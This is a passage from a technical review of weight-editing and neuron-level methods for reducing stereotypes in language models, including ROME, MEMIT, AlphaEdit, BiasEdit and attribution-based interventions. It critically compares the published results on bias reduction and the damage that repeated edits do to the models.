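Restricted fine-tuning gives better evidence of transfer because it did little damage to the model. Training on sentences about race reversed 21.90% of the profession stereotypes, slightly more than training on professions did.

### Causal tracing to choose words

Yan and colleagues tried to limit the damage by training on only some of the words in each target. They tested two ways of choosing these words, both with ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer.

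The rule-based method drops any words that both sentences share at the beginning, along with determiners, auxiliary verbs, punctuation, pronouns and prepositions. For the guitarist, this would leave roughly "nerdy playing audience". This is a drawback for gender stereotypes because the rule removes "he" and "she", the words that LSDM and DAMA are designed to balance.

The other method uses causal tracing to select target tokens rather than layers. It adds noise to the subject's embeddings, measures how far the probability of each target token falls, and trains on the five tokens with the largest falls. It uses only the clean and corrupted runs of the usual procedure and doesn't restore any activations, so it can't show where in the network the model stores a stereotype.

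| Words used for training | Success after 16 edits | After 64 | After 256 | After 929 | Facts kept after 929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole target | 63.07 | 59.37 | 47.00 | 40.44 | 1.36 |
| Five words chosen by tracing | 52.84 | 54.17 | 53.52 | 53.18 | 5.67 |
| Words chosen by the rule | 71.59 | 78.65 | 78.65 | 71.13 | 8.86 |

After all 929 edits, the success rate was 12.7 percentage points higher with tracing than with training on the whole target, and 30.7 points higher with the rule. Neither method prevented most of the damage, and even with the rule, the model's predictions changed on more than 90% of the factual prompts. Backward transfer was 0.90% with the whole target, 1.58% with tracing and 2.91% with the rule.

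Tracing may do worse because it finds words that depend on the subject, while the edit needs to strengthen a word that the model does *not* associate with the subject. Adding noise to "guitarist" probably makes "playing" much less likely but may hardly affect "nerdy". Yan and colleagues did not compare tracing with five randomly chosen words, so tracing's gain over training on the whole target might come only from training on fewer words.

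### How the disturbances add up

Repeated edits cause damage because each one also changes the output for other inputs with overlapping keys, as in the example of LSDM's spillover. With ROME, the effect of $n$ successive edits to one layer on any key $k$ is

$$W_n k = W_0 k + \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(k)\,r_i, \qquad r_i = v_i - W_{i-1}k_i$$

where $r_i$ is the change wanted by edit $i$, and $s_i(k)$ is the fraction of it that $k$ receives. Suppose every $r_i$ has length one and an unrelated key receives 2% of each. If the changes point in random directions, 929 edits move that key's output by about $0.02\sqrt{929}$, or 0.6. If they all point the same way, they move it by 18.6. Edits to occupations may be closer to the second case than edits to assorted facts, because every correction to a male-leaning occupation pushes towards "she".

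The formula for $r_i$ uses the weights left by the previous edit, so each edit compensates for earlier spillover at its own key. It doesn't compensate for spillover at other keys unless the method protects them separately.

### Damage from repeated factual edits

The clearest measurements of this damage come from factual edits. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and two 7B Llama models with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and KN, a method that changes individual neurons, then tested them on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarization and dialogue. Performance fluctuated but generally fell as the number of edits rose. With MEND and MEMIT, it also usually fell as each batch included more facts. In some cases, a single KN edit reduced performance on every task to almost zero.

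They also measured how much the weights changed after successive ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, by summing the absolute changes to all the weights in the edited matrix.

| Edits | Distance from original weights | Share of weights changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,248 | 52.2% |

Fifteen edits moved the weights about seven times as far as one edit did, so the changes partly cancelled out but still added up quickly. Gu and colleagues' remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of changes that are largest relative to the original weights and discards the rest. It preserved over 94% of editing performance and reduced the damage on most tasks, though some, such as sentiment analysis, remained hard to protect.

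The damage can also be sudden. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts with no subject repeated within a sample. At first almost every edit succeeded, but the models slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at four language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget nearly all the earlier ones and fail all four tasks.

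These disabling edits moved the layer's weights by an average normalized distance of $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$, about 400 times as far as a normal edit. An editor could therefore detect many of them from the size of the update before applying it. The gradual forgetting is harder to catch because it appeared while new edits were still working. Checking only whether the latest edit succeeded would have missed it.

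### Bias introduced by factual edits

Some of the damage affects what a model writes about social groups. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) replaced biographical facts, such as a person's gender, citizenship or field of work, with false ones and checked for new bias. They were not trying to reduce bias. They compared MEMIT, MEND and restricted fine-tuning on GPT-J, and used MEMIT on four Llama 2 and Mistral models.

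Editing one fact about a person often made the model less accurate on other facts about that person. Before editing, GPT-J gave the highest probability to the correct field of work for 24% of the people in the gender test. After an edit to the person's gender, this fell to 17% with fine-tuning, 7% with MEMIT and 2% with MEND. Halevy and colleagues interpret such losses as a sign that the model links gender with occupation.

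That may be part of the explanation, but MEMIT edits to a person's birthplace also cut this accuracy from 22% to 12%. MEMIT takes its key from the person's name, so the edit affects every question about that person. An edit with a key from "nurse" would likewise affect questions about nurses' training or pay.

Editing a fact about one person also affected the model's answers about other people. In Mistral-instruct, the model with the most losses, confidence in the correct answer fell in about a third of the 30 combinations of racial group and property. The abstract emphasizes Asian and African subjects, but Western Europe was also among the most affected regions of origin. The Mistral models and Llama 2 also lost more confidence in facts about men than in facts about women, so the edits did not simply reinforce familiar biases.

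The results for generated text are more worrying. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of passages that GPT-J wrote before and after a MEMIT edit, and marked which passage showed more of each flaw. A positive score means the flaw was more common after the edit.

| Property edited | Sexism | Xenophobia | Racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.509 | −0.009 | −0.014 |
| Citizenship | 0.004 | 0.172 | 0.059 |
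| Field of work | 0.027 | −0.008 | 0.004 |

The increases in sexism after gender edits, and in xenophobia and racism after citizenship edits, were statistically significant. After one edit from male to female, the model wrote that the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow "is a female cat".

Most of the gender edits changed the subject from a man to a woman, and most of the citizenship edits replaced a European country with one in Asia, Africa or the Middle East. The edited model's text might therefore reflect biases about women or foreigners that the model already had. To separate these from bias created by the edit, Halevy and colleagues could have compared the edited model's text with the original model's text about people it already identified as women. Either way, a model that passed ordinary tests of editing success could still produce biased text.

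### AlphaEdit: forbidding changes to protected keys

MEMIT discourages changes to existing knowledge by penalizing them. AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead tries to rule them out. It starts with keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and finds the directions in which these keys hardly vary from zero. A projection matrix $P$ keeps only those directions. Multiplying any update $\Delta$ by $P$ then gives

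$$\Delta P K_0 \approx 0$$

so the edited layer returns almost the same values as before for all the sampled keys. The full update is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1}$$

As in MEMIT, $K_1$ holds the new keys and $R$ holds the desired changes at those keys. $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method protects with a penalty. The identity matrix $I$ keeps the update small.

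Protecting some keys can increase the disturbance to others. Suppose all the sampled keys lie along $(1, 0)$ and the edit has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. Without protection, the smallest update that makes the full change $r$ is $r\,(0.8, 0.6)$, written as a column times a row. It would also change the output for the sampled keys by $0.8\,r$. AlphaEdit can use only the second coordinate, so its update is $r\,(0, 1.67)$, ignoring the terms that limit its size. This update makes the full change at the edited key and none at the sampled keys, but it changes the output for a key outside the sample, such as $(0, 1)$, by $1.67\,r$ instead of $0.6\,r$.

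Fang and colleagues made 2,000 factual edits in successive batches of 100. In the table, success is the percentage of edits after which the model prefers the new answer to the old one. The score for neighbours is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still prefers the correct answer.

| Model | Success, MEMIT | Success, AlphaEdit | Neighbours, unedited | Neighbours, MEMIT | Neighbours, AlphaEdit |
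|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.65 | 98.90 | 89.48 | 51.56 | 67.88 |
| GPT-J | 98.55 | 99.75 | 83.11 | 63.64 | 75.48 |
| GPT-2 XL | 94.70 | 99.50 | 78.53 | 60.50 | 66.39 |

AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on both measures in all three models. Llama 3 kept its scores on six general tests after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while other editors had brought those scores close to zero by 2,000. But Llama 3's score for neighbours fell by more than 20 points with AlphaEdit. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and it is approximate even for those because real keys vary at least slightly in nearly every direction.

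These results concern facts, but LSDM uses MEMIT's update, so it would be easy to add the same projection. An editor could include the keys for "mother" and "king" in $K_0$ to protect words that are gendered by definition. Occupations are harder because, if the Wikipedia sample already contains keys like the one for "nurse", the projection will block part of the correction to that word or require a much larger update in the remaining directions.

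### Retesting AlphaEdit on newer models and more edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code and got nearly the same success rates and scores for neighbours after 2,000 edits. They also tested newer models. In Qwen2.5 3B, AlphaEdit reached a success rate of 99.80%, and the score for neighbours fell only from 84.01 to 79.97. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate was 45.25%. They think this is because Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the running vector, which AlphaEdit's calculations do not account for.

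The method also failed on Phi-3, with a success rate of 48.85%. But the unedited model already preferred the false answer on 46.35% of the prompts, compared with 7.80% for Llama 3 8B, so the test may not have worked properly on Phi-3.

When they continued to 10,000 edits, they found a sharp decline at around 5,000:

| Model | Success after 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
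| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe, since further edits should not repair a damaged model. Suresh and Hariharan say it could be an evaluation error. The general tests give clearer evidence of a limit in Llama 3 8B. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by the 10,000th edit, and its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

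A debiasing project might never need so many edits. Cai and colleagues covered 299 occupations, and Yan and colleagues edited 929 stereotypes. The more serious finding for such a project is that the edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though their success rates matched the original results. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the text-generation code. Correcting it mostly fixed the unedited models' scores, but the edited models' text remained incoherent. The researchers could not determine whether AlphaEdit or another fault in the code was responsible. Like the success rates, the usual tests of stereotyping could miss incoherent text, because they compare the probabilities of given words or sentences.

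## Choosing the edit site by comparing blocks or scoring neurons: BiasEdit and later methods

Yan and colleagues edited the layers used in earlier work on facts and tried no others. In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced stereotypes in one model and compared edits to the lowest and highest blocks of four models. They traced the strongest feed-forward effects to the lower blocks, but edits to the upper blocks did less damage. Two methods from 2026 score individual neurons instead of tracing layers, and for one of them the same intervention was also tried on randomly chosen neurons.

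### Turning gradients into weight updates

BiasEdit uses StereoSet sentences in sets of three, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", the same sentence with "determined", and a meaningless version with "fish". It edits the down-projections of one to three blocks and trains a small editor network for them:

1. The model processes the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and a debiasing loss measures how differently it treats them.
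2. BiasEdit computes the gradient of this loss for the down-projection $W$, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss.
3. The editor network turns the gradient into an update, which BiasEdit adds to $W$.

Ordinary fine-tuning takes many small steps against the gradient. The editor network instead learns from examples to produce the whole change at once, as in MEND, one of the editors that Yan and colleagues tested. With $\tilde W$ for the edited weights, the debiasing loss is

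$$\mathcal{L}_d = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\tilde W}(x_{\text{stereo}})\,\|\,P_{\tilde W}(x_{\text{anti}})\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\tilde W}(x_{\text{anti}})\,\|\,P_{\tilde W}(x_{\text{stereo}})\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, so the loss includes both orders and treats the sentences alike. An edit that overshoots and reverses the stereotype raises the loss again. A second loss keeps the model's treatment of the meaningless sentence close to the original:

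$$\mathcal{L}_r = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_W(x_{\text{meaningless}})\,\|\,P_{\tilde W}(x_{\text{meaningless}})\big)$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_d + \lambda\mathcal{L}_r$, with $\lambda$ between 1 and 5. The published formulas don't specify how to compute a divergence from $P(x)$. A divergence compares two distributions, but Xu and colleagues define $P(x)$ as a single number, the average log probability of the tokens in a sentence.

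### Results on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

One set of editors handled gender, race and religion together. The table gives the StereoSet stereotype scores before and after editing, and the change in the language modelling score.

| Model | Edited blocks | Gender | Race | Religion | Change in language modelling score (gender, race, religion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Last three | 65.58 → 49.42 | 61.63 → 56.34 | 62.57 → 53.55 | −8.82, −5.12, −1.92 |
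| Gemma 2B | Second to last | 69.25 → 48.59 | 64.21 → 55.86 | 62.39 → 47.36 | −4.78, −4.35, −5.44 |
| Mistral 7B | Last three | 70.19 → 46.24 | 64.97 → 51.46 | 56.09 → 50.42 | −8.81, −8.59, −0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last two | 72.25 → 49.18 | 65.01 → 53.51 | 60.87 → 51.13 | −13.42, −11.77, −10.02 |

BiasEdit's scores were closer to 50 than those of four older methods in eleven of the twelve comparisons. On CrowS-Pairs, it brought every score to within five points of 50. Llama 3's gender score, for example, fell from 62.50 to 52.39, and Mistral's fell from 65.62 to 49.65.

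These scores probably overstate how fair an edited model would be on new sentences. At test time, the editors receive the test pairs and compute a separate update for each batch. Xu and colleagues then average over the edited models, so each score apparently measures how well an edit corrects the sentences it was computed from. The words that fill the blanks in the test sentences do not appear in the training data, so the editors learned a correction that carries over to new terms. But a developer who wants a single fair model needs an edit that also works on sentences the editors never received.

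A test with synonyms gives only limited evidence of this. The unedited models' gender scores on this test were already between 45 and 53, so the edit had little to correct. Mistral's gender score went from 48.20 to 58.17, further from 50. Llama 3's three edited scores match those from the main test to within 0.01, which looks like a copying error.

Xu and colleagues write that BiasEdit has little to no impact on language modelling, but Llama 3's language modelling score fell by at least 10 points for every kind of bias. The models lost less on general tests. Llama 3 lost 4.82 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and the other eleven changes, on BoolQ, OpenBookQA and COPA, were under 2 points. Each of these models had received only one batch of edits, so the results don't show whether BiasEdit avoids the damage that builds up over repeated edits.

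Without the retention loss, GPT-2 medium's stereotype scores were fairly close to 50, at 52.55 for gender and 45.73 for religion. But its language modelling score fell by 52 to 62 points. It was about 41 after the gender edit, so the model preferred the meaningless sentence more often than not. The retention loss prevents this drop, but it preserves only how the model treats meaningless sentences. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the edited models still knew, for example, that "mother" is female.

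### Traced blocks and edited blocks

Xu and colleagues ran the tracing on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks, using 500 StereoSet sentences. They added noise to the words that name a group, such as "girls", and measured the absolute difference between the log probabilities of the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Like the pronoun gap, this measure does not show the direction of the bias.

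Feed-forward layers 0 to 5 had much larger effects than the attention layers for gender, with a peak at layer 5, as did feed-forward layers 0 to 10 for race. The upper layers also had strong effects at the token just before the stereotyped word. Cai and colleagues and Limisiewicz and colleagues had also found an early site and a later one.

They then edited the first three and last three blocks of all four models, separately and in combination. Edits to the lower blocks reduced the language modelling score more, especially in Mistral and Llama 3. Edits to the upper blocks gave the best trade-off, and all the main results come from them. The feed-forward layers with the largest traced effects were therefore not the best to edit.

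Xu and colleagues suggest that lower blocks handle basic patterns such as syntax, and that changes there spread and grow as later blocks process them. This is a plausible explanation of the damage from an edit, but it doesn't explain where the stereotype comes from.

BiasEdit described how its tracing relates to its editing but did not test the connection. It traced only GPT-2 medium, although the difference between lower and upper edits was clearest in Mistral and Llama 3. Even in GPT-2 medium, it never edited layer 5, where the gender trace peaked, or any block in the middle of the network. It also did not check whether sentences with stronger traces in a block were easier to correct there. Tracing had found strong effects near both ends of the network, so the results could have been used to justify editing either the lower or the upper blocks.

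The comparison is still useful for choosing a site by trial. By editing a few candidate blocks and measuring both the stereotype and the damage, Xu and colleagues found a site they would not have chosen based on the feed-forward peak. However, the best site varied from the last three blocks to the second-to-last block alone, and they report the best result among the sites they tried. If they chose the site by its test scores, the results in the table are somewhat too favourable.

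### Scoring neurons at the down-projection

Editing a whole down-projection matrix changes how a layer uses all its neurons, which are the entries of the matrix's input vector. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) tried to find and remove the few neurons that respond most to a person's age, race or religion. They used two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Salamandra 2B, a model trained largely on Spanish.

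The feed-forward layers in these models multiply two vectors entry by entry before the down-projection:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,a$$

SiLU is a smooth function applied to each entry separately, and each entry of $a$ is one neuron's activation. The method compares these activations for pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought". For neuron $i$ in layer $l$, the score is

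$$\text{BiasScore}_{i,l} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left|\,\mu\big(a^{(1)}_{i,l,p}\big) - \mu\big(a^{(2)}_{i,l,p}\big)\right|$$

where $P$ is the set of prompt pairs and $\mu$ is the average over all tokens in a prompt. The English set has 70 pairs covering five attributes.

The last layer had the highest average score in all 30 combinations of model, language and attribute, but this does not necessarily mean the stereotypes are stored there. The score is not scaled by a neuron's usual activation, so a layer with larger activations tends to score higher. In addition, the score measures how a neuron responds to the attribute, whereas causal tracing measures the effect on the prediction.

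The absolute value discards the direction of the response. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.4 higher for "Christian" in one pair and 0.3 higher for "Muslim" in another. Its score is 0.35, although the two responses nearly cancel out. A neuron that counteracts the stereotype can also score as highly as one that reinforces it, so removing a high-scoring neuron can strengthen the stereotype.

### Zeroing up to 40 neurons

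Martra and colleagues removed the highest-scoring neurons permanently by setting their weights in all three matrices to zero. The table shows the effect on BBQ's questions about religion. A positive score means the model's answers lean towards the stereotype.

| Model | Neurons removed | Score when the context leaves the answer open | Score when the context gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
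| | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the smaller model, removing five neurons lowered one score and raised the other, and removing 40 raised both. In the larger model, removing 20 reduced the first score by three-quarters and reversed the second. Martra and colleagues attribute these mixed results to the missing sign and do not claim that the method reliably reduces bias. They see the 20-neuron result as the clearest evidence that the selected neurons affect how the model handles religion.

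Some of the changes involve very few answers. All the scores for open questions are multiples of 1/600, which suggests a test of 600 questions. If so, the fall from 5.33 to 3.67 could come from five answers switching from the stereotyped option to its opposite. The 1B model also answered only 31.1% of all BBQ questions correctly, less than expected from guessing among three options, so small disturbances may change its answers.

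After four of the edits to the 1B model, scores on five general tests averaged 99.49% of the original. Martra and colleagues conclude that the model uses separable circuits for demographic attributes and general capabilities. However, these four edits removed at most 20 of 131,072 neurons, and removing 20 neurons almost anywhere might have done as little harm. Martra and colleagues also do not report general test scores for the 40-neuron edit, or for the 20-neuron edit that changed the 3B model's answers about religion.

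### What random neurons would show

Any intervention on a model can change its stereotype score, so to test whether the choice of neurons mattered, researchers need to repeat the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If the score changes just as much, the method for choosing neurons added nothing. Das and colleagues ran this kind of control for toxic text when they compared random layers with traced ones.

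Martra and colleagues report no test with random or lower-scoring neurons, but one of their Spanish results hints at what such a test might find. Removing five neurons selected for age from Salamandra moved its religion score on open questions from −9.72 to −14.81. This change of about five points is slightly larger than the one in Llama 3.2 3B after removing 20 neurons selected for religion. Martra and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap between the neurons for different attributes, but it could also be a general effect of disturbing the last layer.

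Comparing the selected neurons with random neurons from the whole network would test the choice of both layer and neuron, while using random neurons from the last layer would test only whether the score identifies the right neurons within that layer. In both cases, the random neurons should have activations of similar size to the selected ones, because removing a neuron whose activation is nearly always close to zero hardly changes anything.

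### Changing activations while the model runs

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, included a random control. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. In each model, they scored the entries of the vector that enters the projection layer, the final matrix, which turns that vector into a score for every token. They call these entries neurons, but the entries lie outside the feed-forward layers and combine the outputs of every block.

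The method first searches for words that lead the model to make confident guesses about a person's group. For gender in Llama 3.1, the strongest adjectives included "gentle" and "nurturing". It then scores each neuron in one of two ways. Forward attribution gives the model a prompt such as "The gender of this sensitive person is" and measures how much the neuron contributes to a confident guess:

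$$\text{Forward-IG}(h_j) = \bar h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\big[H\big(p(d \mid \alpha \bar h_j)\big)\big]^{-1}}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\bar h_j$ is the neuron's actual value and $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities for the groups $d$. Entropy is low when one group gets most of the probability. With two groups, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give $1/H \approx 3.1$, and equal probabilities give about 1.4. The integral, called an integrated gradient, adds up the neuron's influence as its value goes from zero to $\bar h_j$. If nothing else changes, the result is $1/H$ at the neuron's actual value minus $1/H$ with the neuron at zero.

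Backward attribution instead gives the model sentences that differ only in the group they name, has it choose among the stereotyped words, and measures how much each neuron contributes to the differences between its choices. It replaces $1/H$ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when each word has the same probability for every group.

The method then sets the highest-scoring 10% to 40% of neurons to a constant $C$, chosen from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It does this each time the model runs and leaves the stored weights unchanged, so a developer can switch it off. BiasEdit and Fairness Pruning instead produce a new set of weights that needs no extra step. In this case the distinction is mainly practical. With $S$ for the selected neurons and $w_j$ for the column of the projection matrix that neuron $j$ multiplies, the token scores become

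$$z = \sum_{j \notin S} w_j h_j + C\sum_{j \in S} w_j$$

The second sum is the same for every text, so a developer could get the same result by zeroing the selected columns and adding a fixed amount to each token's score. The settings also differ between kinds of bias, so one setting might not work equally well for all of them.

### How well the selected neurons worked

On StereoSet, forward attribution lowered Llama 3.1's gender stereotype score from 77.34 to 68.75, and backward attribution lowered it to 69.84. Llama 3.2's score fell from 82.40 to 69.60 with forward attribution and to 67.46 with backward attribution. Language modelling scores in the two Llama models changed by less than 3 points. Mistral's language modelling scores for nationality and profession fell by about 8 points with backward attribution.

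On BBQ, backward attribution raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 54.50% to 74.46% on questions whose context doesn't give the answer, while accuracy on questions whose context does fell only from 91.18% to 88.95%. Prompting the model to be fair also worked well. In Llama 3.2, it gave a higher average accuracy than either kind of attribution, although it lowered accuracy more when the context gave the answer.

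The largest effects were on WinoBias, where the model chooses between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped pronoun. The table shows the difference between the percentages of the two choices, next to the results for random neurons.

| Model | Unedited | Forward, selected | Forward, random | Backward, selected | Backward, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.26 | 5.06 | 25.65 | 1.02 | 19.70 |
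| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.42 | 18.68 | 53.59 | 3.04 | 56.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.47 | 17.93 | 33.28 | 12.38 | 23.84 |

Selected neurons worked better than random ones in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that the choice of neurons mattered. On StereoSet, Lin and colleagues chose random neurons 50 times for each kind of bias. For Llama 3.1, forward attribution gave fairer results than random neurons for all four kinds, though its language modelling score was slightly lower for profession.

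Lin and colleagues write that editing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce bias on WinoBias, but in Llama 3.2 it reduced the gap by more than a third. That is about half the reduction from forward attribution and two-fifths of that from backward attribution. This control suggests that only part of the effect of either method came from choosing the right neurons.

A model can also have a small gap without choosing fairly. If the stereotyped answers are divided evenly between "he" and "she", a model that always chooses "he" has a gap of zero. Setting neurons to a constant could produce this by adding a fixed amount to one pronoun's score. Lin and colleagues do not report results for the two pronouns separately. The BBQ results make this a less likely explanation for the whole method, since the models still answered most questions correctly when the context gave the answer.

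### How fair the random control was

Lin and colleagues searched 20 combinations of the constant $C$ and the share of neurons to find good settings for the selected neurons, then used the same settings for the random ones. But the best constant for one set may be a poor choice for another, and the choice affects the score. In Llama 3.1, setting the top 20% of neurons from forward attribution to −1 gave a gender stereotype score of 68.80, while setting them to 1 gave 74.19. A stronger control would also search for the best settings for each random set, as Wang and Veitch did with attention heads.

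Lin and colleagues may also have favoured the selected neurons by choosing the search settings using the test questions. They describe separate validation and test halves for most of StereoSet, but the Llama 3.1 scores in their search tables match the final results almost exactly. The match could also mean that they printed test scores for every setting. For religion, they had too few questions to make a split.

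The random neurons came from the same vector as the selected ones, so comparing the two tests the choice of neurons but not the choice of layer. Lin and colleagues also compared neurons after the first layer with neurons at the end of the network in both Llama models, but tried no layers in between. Attribution scores were much weaker after the first layer, and the end of the network did better on a combined measure of fairness and language modelling in 13 of 16 comparisons, with one tie. The scores therefore broadly predicted which site would work better. But a change just before the output acts directly on the next token, so always intervening there would have done as well as following the scores.
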